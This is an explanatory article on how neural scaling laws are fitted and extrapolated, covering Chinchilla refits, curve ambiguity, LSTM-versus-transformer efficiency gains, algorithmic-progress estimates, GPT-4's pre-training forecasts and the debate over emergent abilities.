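The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow error bars. To estimate uncertainty, researchers draw a random sample from the original runs, refit the curve, and repeat this many times to see how much the constants vary. In Hoffmann's analysis, each refit stopped near its starting point, so the constants hardly varied. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times wider and calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

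The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The published constants had implied about 70. Another re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice still held.

The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data is more stable than the fitted curve behind it. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, the exponent for model size stayed at 0.51 and the best ratio moved only to about 26 tokens per parameter, but the floor rose to 1.89 and B grew sixfold. The ratio also becomes uncertain far from the data. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

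### Different curves with nearly the same fitting error

A better optimiser would have prevented Hoffmann's mistake. Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much uncertainty remains when the optimiser works properly. They borrowed the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models explain the same data about equally well.

Their clearest case is the artificial data mentioned earlier. They generated ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP from a curve made of two power laws, with an exponent of 0.47 up to about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 beyond it, and added 2 percent noise. They then fitted the usual curve with a floor, a scale and one exponent. Two different starting guesses gave two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12 percent. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest run, the two curves are 74.6-fold apart in compute. The researchers designed the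 data to be ambiguous, so the example shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

All the curves whose fitting error is within 1 percent of the best predict losses between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The curve that generated the data gives about 0.045, far below that range. This curve has no floor, but the fitted formula can bend only by approaching one, so its fits represent the change of exponent as the start of levelling off. A forecaster who has picked the wrong formula can therefore miss the true value even after considering all of that formula's good fits.

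Mlodozeniec and Frei then turned to four published sets of real training runs.

| Set | Runs fitted | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |
| Delphi (Marin Project) | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 |
| DCLM (Apple) | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 |

For each set, they fitted the three-term formula with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other curves that fit at least as well, and picked the ones that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute. The compute needed for a given loss differed between these extremes by a factor of 14 on one set and up to 146 on another. The search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true range may be wider.

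Some of this spread is due to poor optimisation. If the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, many mediocre curves count as "at least as good" as its result. Mlodozeniec and Frei could measure the shortfall because their method gives a guaranteed lower limit on the fitting error. The standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. Adding starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

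In the artificial example, the ambiguity comes almost entirely from the data, not from poor optimisation, since the better of the two fits is provably within 0.02 percent of the minimum. For the real runs, nobody has separated the two causes yet. A guaranteed range of predictions for five constants, at the narrow tolerances these fits need, would have taken more computing power than the researchers had. The 14- to 146-fold figures therefore measure the risk of trusting the standard procedure, and a perfect optimiser might remove much of that risk.

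When several curves fit the existing runs equally well, only larger runs can show which one predicts best. Delphi used seven larger runs, up to 10^23 FLOP, to check forecasts at roughly 300 times the compute of the fitted runs.

### Ruling out whole regions of curves

The guarantees come from a technique called branch and bound, which discards large groups of curves without trying them one at a time. It starts by rewriting the formula. For a single input x, such as compute, the curve L = E + A/x^α becomes

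L = E + K · r^s, with s = log(x/x_min), K = A/x_min^α and r = e^(−α)

Here x_min is the input of the smallest run, and K is how far that run's loss is above the floor. In the original form, raising A raises the curve, while raising α lowers it. In the new form, raising E, K or r never lowers the prediction for any fitted run.

The program then uses a "box", which is a range of values for each constant. Setting every constant to its lowest value gives the lowest loss that any curve in the box predicts for a run, and setting them all to their highest values gives the highest. If the measured loss lies outside these limits, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer limit.

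In the earlier example of three runs, the smallest run has a loss of 3.00 at a relative compute of 1. Its s is zero, so the predicted loss is E + K. In a box where E is between 1.0 and 1.2 and K is between 1.2 and 1.3, no curve predicts more than 2.5. Every prediction is therefore too low by at least 0.5, and the program can discard the whole box after one calculation.

The program converts these unavoidable misses into penalties and averages them to get a lower limit on the fitting error within the box. It discards the box if this limit is higher than the error of the best curve found so far. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks both halves, whose limits are tighter because each half contains fewer curves. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best curve by more than a chosen tolerance.

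A variant of the search finds the range of forecasts from near-best curves. It examines boxes in order of the highest loss their curves could predict at the target scale, starting with the highest, and discards boxes that cannot contain a near-best curve. When it reaches a box that contains only near-best curves, the highest prediction in that box is the upper edge of the range. The same search in reverse, starting with the lowest possible loss, finds the lower edge.

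With three constants, computing each edge of a range took less than a minute. The worst-case computing time rises exponentially with the number of constants, so the five-constant ranges were infeasible to compute. The method also treats the measured losses as fixed, but Mlodozeniec and Frei note that repeating the runs with different random starting values would move the points and, with them, the set of near-best curves.

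### More runs and better habits

A developer can try to reduce the ambiguity by choosing the small runs well. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected training records from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. In each model family, they left out the largest size and measured how well the smaller ones predicted its loss.

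Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models for a fit, and these can be small. Sizes close to the target generally help, but one odd run can spoil a fit, and using more small models reduces its effect. In the Pythia family, predictions remained reliable for a model 34 times larger than those in the fit. The researchers also advise including losses recorded during training as well as the final ones, except for those from the first 10 billion tokens. In some families, excluding these early losses cut the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

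The best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. Repeating a run with a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5 percent, which leaves little room for improvement. This is accurate enough for many comparisons between designs. It is also much better than assuming that the large model will only match the best small one, which was wrong by 18 percent on average. But 4 percent of a loss of 1.88 is about 0.08, the same as the gap between the published and refitted Chinchilla curves at a trillion parameters, where the compute estimates differ 50-fold. A developer who followed all this advice could still be unable to tell those two curves apart.

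Choshen and colleagues also suggest that the formula may have more constants than necessary. Across model families, A rises and falls with α, and B mostly does the same with β, so three combined quantities capture 99.5 percent of the variation in all five constants. If these links reflect how models scale, they would make curves much easier to determine. They could also be a by-product of the ambiguity in fitting, because raising A and α together barely changes the predictions near the data. Distinguishing between these explanations would require families with enough runs to estimate each constant separately.

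Fitting choices also matter, and researchers often don't report them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, only 19 provided their analysis code, and most did not meaningfully test their law. Just 13 included models with more than 2 billion parameters.

The survey's authors then refitted three sets of runs, changing one choice at a time:

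- Starting from Hoffmann's published constants on the recovered Chinchilla runs gave back nearly the same constants, though the full grid of starting points found a lower fitting error.
- On their own models, of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the full grid produced the law that differed most from Chinchilla's.
- Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter led to a best ratio below 18 at large budgets, and using only runs with at least 22 led to one above 22.
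- Kaplan's formula consistently implied that the best amount of training text was a single token.

Anyone would reject the last result as absurd, but the others look like ordinary findings, and someone who saw only one of those fits would have no reason to doubt it. Li and colleagues are also less convinced than Choshen's group about using losses from the middle of training, which made their fits more stable only some of the time. They recommend covering a wide range of tokens per parameter, trying many starting points and fitting fewer constants at once, but say that no set of rules guarantees a good fit. These practices make an unstable curve easier to notice, but determining its shape would still require runs at scales where the candidate curves diverge.

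### Formulas that can bend

If the usual three-term formula has the wrong shape, extra runs at small scale will only estimate the wrong constants more precisely. As with Kaplan's power law, a close fit does little to reveal the problem. On the runs where the *Skaling* formula cut the error for larger models to a third, the three-term formula still explained 99.5 percent of the variation, compared with 99.8 percent for the *Skaling* formula.

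Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible option in 2023, the broken neural scaling law. It joins several power laws smoothly, so the slope can change more than once. With one bend, it is

L = a + b · x^(−c) · (1 + (x^g/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

The constant a is the floor, b is the scale, c is the exponent before the bend, d sets where the bend comes and f sets how gradual it is. Well below the bend, the long bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. Well above it, the exponent becomes c + g. This curve could describe the artificial data for which the standard formula gave misleading results. But it has six constants, and every further bend adds three, so it fits small sets of runs even more easily than the standard formula does, and its constants are harder to determine.

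*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several inputs, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. Its formula can also describe performance getting worse again, as happens when a model overfits or the learning rate is too high. On runs beyond the fitted range, the formula gave the best predictions in 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On runs from Hoffmann's group, its typical error was about 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the three-term formula. These results are a good reason to use flexible formulas when a developer has many runs that vary in several ways.

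Caballero and colleagues also looked for the limit of what such a formula can predict, using a puzzle called sparse parity. The model sees 40 bits and has to learn whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. It makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, and then it improves. The formula predicted this behaviour when the fitted points came close enough to the bends. They then simulated the task without noise, as if averaging over endless repeats, and found that a forecast past a bend still needs points close enough to it.

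Suppose, for example, that a bend adds 0.1 to the exponent, that f is also 0.1, and that the largest run has a thousandth of the compute at which the bend occurs. The bend then changes the part of that run's loss above the floor by 0.01 percent. Ordinary variation between runs is hundreds of times larger, so a flexible formula can't reveal a bend that lies well beyond the data, though it can describe one that has started to show.

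### Deriving the exponent from text

All these methods estimate the exponent from trained models of different scales. If researchers could calculate it from the text itself, they would have one fewer constant to fit to the runs. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the case in which only the amount of training text limits the loss.

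Their theory uses two properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. Given n preceding tokens, the uncertainty about the next one exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−p). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, its strength is proportional to n^(−q).

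A model can learn to use a link only if the link stands out from chance patterns in the training text. In a sample of D tokens, chance patterns have a strength of about D^(−1/2), so the most distant usable link satisfies

n^(−q) ≈ D^(−1/2), which gives n ≈ D^(1/(2q))

More text therefore lets the model make use of a longer stretch of context. If it quickly learns to use everything within that stretch, its loss exceeds the floor by about n^(−p), and substituting for n gives

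L − E ∝ D^(−p/(2q))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the researchers measured p ≈ 0.325 and q ≈ 0.88. These values predict an exponent of 0.185, which means that doubling the training text lets the model use context from about 48 percent further back and cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 12 percent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Models trained on different amounts of each text followed curves consistent with these predictions, and the researchers had not adjusted the theory to match them.

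Knowing the exponent would make the estimated floor much less sensitive to errors in the runs. In the earlier three-run example, an error of 0.01 in the middle run moved the estimated floor by 0.14 to 0.20. If the developer already knew that the exponent was 0.15, the same error would move the estimate by only about 0.005. But if the exponent were off by 7 percent, which is the uncertainty of the TinyStories prediction, the estimate would still shift by about 0.06.

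The theory doesn't supply the floor or the scale of the curve, and it doesn't cover the penalty for model size. Measuring p also requires training a model on a large sample of the text, because counting every possible context is impossible. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory only where models could use a few tens of tokens of context. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read over 100,000 at once, and it is not known whether the same mechanism controls their loss. The theory could fix the shape of a developer's curve only if it held at that scale and for the developer's own mixture of text. The developer would still have to find the floor from training runs.

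## LSTMs and transformers: comparing methods at small scale

A comparison between two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer, suggests that the exponent of a scaling curve depends on the training method as well as the text. If so, the gap between two methods can change with scale, and a developer can't rely on comparing them only at small sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design until about 2017, processes text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what came before in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all large language models, lets each token draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. In very small models, the transformer needs about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. Its advantage seems to grow with scale, but estimates of that growth differ enormously.

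### Multipliers that grow with compute

Suppose an older and a newer method have the same floor, E. Above it, the older method's loss falls as K₁ · C^−a and the newer one's as K₂ · C^−b. If the newer method reaches some loss with compute C, the older one needs a larger amount, C_old, to match it:

K₁ · C_old^−a = K₂ · C^−b

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

M = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

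If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If they are 0.05 and 0.06, it grows as C^0.2, or tenfold over five orders of magnitude. A method that halves the compute needed in a small test would then cut it by 95 percent in a run 100,000 times larger.

The small test can also make the worse method look better. With the same exponents, a newer method that needs twice the older one's compute in the test catches up once compute has grown 32-fold. If the newer method's exponent were 0.052 instead of 0.06, catching up would take a 33-million-fold increase, so in practice the older method would stay ahead.

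A few runs rarely determine an exponent that precisely. With runs at relative compute 1, 10 and 100, a 1 percent error in the largest run's loss above the floor shifts the exponent by about 0.002. The tenfold growth could then be anything from 6-fold to 17-fold. Choshen's group found that a different random start can change a loss by up to 3.5 percent. Two errors of that size in opposite directions could hide the difference between 0.05 and 0.06.

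If both methods share the same loss floor, E, its value matters less here than in a forecast of loss. A developer can measure the ratio b/a without knowing E, because the ratio depends only on how much extra compute each method needs for the same drop in loss.

### Ablations and scaling runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a decade of efficiency gains. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part of the modern model with its predecessor and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

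| Modern part | Older part | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains are modest, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, to approximate the original 2017 transformer, the separate results implied a multiplier of 3.55. The fitted curves gave 1.33, though a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7. The researchers suggest that an old part does worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for, so reverting one part at a time exaggerates the value of its modern replacement. Even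 after adding published estimates for better data, tokenization and other changes, they could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at this scale.

They then trained both designs at eight widths, with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters for the LSTMs and 1.6 to 29 million for the transformers. After subtracting a shared loss floor of 1.9, they fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents imply that lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much compute for a transformer and nearly 100 times as much for an LSTM. The modern transformer and the 2017-style one had almost the same exponent, so the later changes mostly shifted the curve without making it steeper.

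The researchers extended both curves to the largest budgets of each year. They estimated a multiplier of 77 for 2017. For 2023, with budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the first version of the paper combined three gains:

- 725-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers that followed Kaplan's split between size and data
- 3.7-fold from adopting Chinchilla's split
- 2.6-fold from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale

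The total was 6,930-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90 percent of it, measured in logarithms, to changes that depend on scale. The switch to Chinchilla's split doesn't change the model's design, but it is one of these changes because the wrong split wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow.

A revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation. With 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves the estimate to 485-fold or 35,860-fold.

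The experiments are stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than of how large that advantage is. The transformer exponent agrees with Porian's results, which range from 0.092 to 0.106, but the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs to check the LSTM exponent against. They cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, in which transformers also had the steeper curve, and a translation study in which a hybrid of the two designs had nearly the same data exponent as pure transformers. The researchers' own runs used passages of only 128 tokens, which may have understated the gap, since transformers are thought to benefit more from long contexts.

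### The eight-month halving time

The gains that Gundlach's group set out to explain came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Instead of training models under controlled conditions, this group collected published results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They fitted the three-term formula with two changes. They left out the floor, which their data could not pin down, and let both penalties shrink with time, t, in years:

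L = A/N^α · e^(−gt) + B/D^β · e^(−ht)

The constants g and h measure how fast better methods reduce the two penalties. The model size needed for a given size penalty then halves every T_N = α · ln 2/g years, and the data needed for a given data penalty halves every T_D = β · ln 2/h years. Because compute is proportional to size times data, it halves every

T = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If the model size and data needed for a given performance each halved every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar rate for compute, with a halving about every 8 months and a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, compute efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold.

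No comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The figure depends on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because the formula uses the same α and β throughout. The researchers listed this as a reason for caution. They also tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in held-out results, compared with 91 percent for the chosen version. The historical record therefore isn't enough to tell whether better methods shift the curve or tilt it, much as different curves can fit the Chinchilla runs almost equally well.

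The assumption has a large effect on the estimate for the transformer. Ho and colleagues put its multiplier at 6.6 for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 for 10^25. Their formula assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the multiplier could hardly grow. Gundlach's first version, which let the slopes differ, gave 725 at a budget close to 10^22 FLOP. Ho's older designs included more than LSTMs, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

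In historical data, newer methods also tended to get larger budgets, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, who found that correcting for this could make estimates of algorithmic progress about ten times smaller.

If multipliers grow with compute, a yearly rate of progress also depends on the method chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same design every year, a transformer with a mixture of experts (an arrangement that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token). Their budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, roughly the historical rate. The design's efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, where the multiplier stays at about 2.

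### Forecasts with more compute or with none

Forecasters who extend the eight-month trend usually assume it would continue even if training budgets stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* recalculates the trend for that case, using the first version of Gundlach's numbers. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at the largest budgets rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Most of the slower trend came from the single switch to transformers. Even 13 months may be too fast, since the first version of Gundlach's paper elsewhere gives a gain of only about 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP.

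The example of the unchanging design may also be too simple. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts over an ordinary transformer grew with compute. The estimated advantage was 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates conflict, but if the advantage does grow, the rate measured against an ordinary transformer would be above zero, and even more of the past gains would depend on scale.

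This makes a limit on the size of training runs look more effective as policy. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, because the compute needed for a given ability is said to fall threefold each year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute budgets, a cap would slow it, and there would be less need to restrict research. This also counts against plans that let runs grow while trying to hold back new methods, because scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice in larger runs. Forethought reckons, for example, that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin today.

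Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which lowers the forecast, but Forethought doesn't conclude that future progress must be slow. A large fixed budget might allow researchers to find methods that nobody could have noticed with a smaller one, and past rates are weak evidence of how many such methods exist. The speed of progress at fixed compute matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own methods without additional chips.

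Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, took a firmer view. With colleagues at the University of Chicago, he tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at every scale gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5, while he estimates the transformer's at 10 to 50 or more at large scale. He argued that the most valuable methods need a lot of compute to discover, so a compute shortage would slow an intelligence explosion. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than outsiders can afford.

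The LSTM runs partly support Davidson. The transformer was already 7.9 times more efficient at the high-loss end of Gundlach's comparison, so someone running a small experiment would have chosen the right design but badly underestimated its value. Josephson tested only one model size and relied on earlier literature to judge which methods improve with scale, so his experiment can't show how often small tests mislead. But crossovers do happen, and Ho's group notes that LSTMs and other older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

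### Tuning the small models

A small experiment can also mislead because one method was better tuned than the other. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings per model size to get an accurate scaling law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. To examine why small models need so many, they varied seven settings at random, including the learning rate and batch size. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

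At those rates, a developer who tries four random combinations has a 72 percent chance of missing this range with the smaller model, but only a 27 percent chance with the larger one. With 16 combinations, the chances are 27 percent and about 0.5 percent. The smallest models therefore tend to have losses that are too high, which makes the curve look too steep. Lourie and colleagues describe the difficulty of the search with an effective number of settings, γ, which fell towards one as models grew. With M combinations, the expected gap between the loss found and the best achievable loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving that gap takes four times as many combinations if γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many if γ is 1.

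This is a reason to be careful with the LSTM exponent. Gundlach's group tuned the learning rate separately for each design but took most of the LSTM's other settings from earlier work on a model with 10 million parameters. If those settings suited some sizes better than others, they would have changed the slope. The researchers acknowledge that a more thorough search could narrow the gap or change the exponents. But they started from settings known to work, so Lourie's counts for random searches don't apply directly.

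With thorough tuning, results from small models can predict the loss of somewhat larger ones very well. Lourie and colleagues tried more than 800 combinations of settings at each of four small sizes, then predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, eight times as large as the biggest model in the fit. The typical error was about 0.004 bits per character. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced the squared error by 98 percent, while different ways of counting parameters made little difference. Counting mattered more in Porian's and Pearce's results, which concerned the best split between model size and data. That split is more sensitive to the counting method than the loss is.

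Lourie and colleagues used predictions of this kind to test where to put a transformer's normalization layers, a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. They fitted curves to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. At the two smaller sizes, they tried about four times as many combinations for the older design, which puts the layers after each block, but many of its runs still clustered around a clearly worse loss. The predicted winner at much larger sizes depended on how they fitted the floor.

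Lourie and colleagues conclude that the law exists at small scale but that long extrapolations from it are unreliable. They recommend comparing methods near the sizes actually trained, and checking whether each becomes easier to tune as it grows. They also restrict the approach to methods trained on the same data, where models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, even though Lourie and others found in 2025 that scores on many individual tests scale irregularly. When the data differ, the model with the lower loss may not be the more capable one.

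## GPT-4's forecast: from predicted loss to predicted ability

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it will write working code or answer questions correctly. Before it finished training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, OpenAI forecast both the model's loss and its coding ability. Both forecasts were close, but the ability forecast covered only part of one coding test, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how many other abilities can be predicted this way.

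### Two forecasts before the end of training

OpenAI couldn't tune GPT-4 through repeated full-size runs, so its researchers developed training methods that behave predictably across scales, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They used these methods to train smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the usual curve with a floor to the models' losses on internal code that was not in the training set. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, they forecast its final loss without using any partial results, and the forecast was very close.

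This long extrapolation worked, but it was a single success by one company. OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the extrapolation.

For the forecast of ability, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged it over a group of problems, and found that it roughly followed a power law in compute, C, with constants α and k:

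−(average log pass rate) = α · C^−k

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, so the negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is 4.6, and this number halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The pass rate then rises to 10, 32 and 56 percent over three such increases. On an ordinary chart, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the power law holds throughout. A model with a hundredth of the first one's compute would have a pass rate of 0.01 percent, so researchers would need about 10,000 attempts to see one success.

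Because such low rates are hard to measure, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four others were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

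The omission matters because a new ability would show up on the hardest problems. OpenAI also published no forecast for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 percent.

The report includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed badly. The task, hindsight neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. For example, accepting a 90 percent chance of losing $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $5 is a bad decision, even for someone who wins. Among OpenAI's smaller models, accuracy fell as the models grew, and a curve fitted to their scores would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

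### Emergent abilities

More often, small models show no trend. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper lists dozens of cases in which scores stayed close to chance up to some amount of compute and then rose well above chance.

| Task | Model that first beat chance | Training compute, FLOP |
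|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Flat scores on a benchmark reveal little about whether the ability will come with the next model or never. For example, Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and suggested training a similar model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Google's PaLM then succeeded with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

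These thresholds also depend on the training method. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, Wei and colleagues found near-random scores for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance despite being trained with less compute. The researchers suggest better training data as one possible reason.

They also found that on six BIG-bench tasks, models below the threshold assigned more and more probability to the right answers as model size increased, even though their scores had not yet improved.

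### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has n tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is

success ≈ p^n

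For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 35.8% |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row above, but the share of fully correct answers rises by about 3 points, then 8, then 24. If each row were a model with ten times the compute of the previous one, the number of wrong tokens would fall in a straight line, while the share of correct answers would make it look as if a new ability had suddenly appeared.

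Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per token gets only 0.08 percent of such answers entirely right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, just like a model that has learned nothing.

The formula also helps to explain why logarithms worked for OpenAI. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−log(success) = n · (−log p)

The term −log p is the model's loss on a token of the answer. If that loss follows a power law in compute, so does the negative logarithm of the success rate, with the same exponent.

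The researchers tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they replaced exact scoring with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, even the small models did better than chance under exact scoring. In BIG-bench, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models by counting a group of handwritten characters as a success only if the model classified all of them correctly.

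They did not conclude that emergence never happens, only that some of the claimed cases are mirages.

### What the scoring explanation leaves out

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the explanation doesn't tell researchers which measures will rise abruptly or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. In the 20-token example, even a close forecast of per-token accuracy, 0.93 when the true value is 0.95, predicts 23 percent correct answers instead of 36. Converting per-token accuracy to whole-answer accuracy is also only approximate because, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, real tokens aren't independent.

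Jason Wei, the lead author of the paper on emergence, replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Partial credit can be misleading, since a model that writes 1,214 instead of 9,214 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 8,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a real example from a task in which models had to unscramble words. Token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and it correlated poorly with exact match. Even a perfect forecast of edit distance would therefore have been little help in predicting how many words the models would get right.

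Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem, because the model only has to pick one option. A question's score can still flip from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable one. To remove that step, researchers can use the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. It made the jumps disappear for LaMDA. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, began to improve only once training loss had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, so scoring alone can't account for the threshold.

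Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast partly because of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability but gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers, which the loss on correct text doesn't measure.

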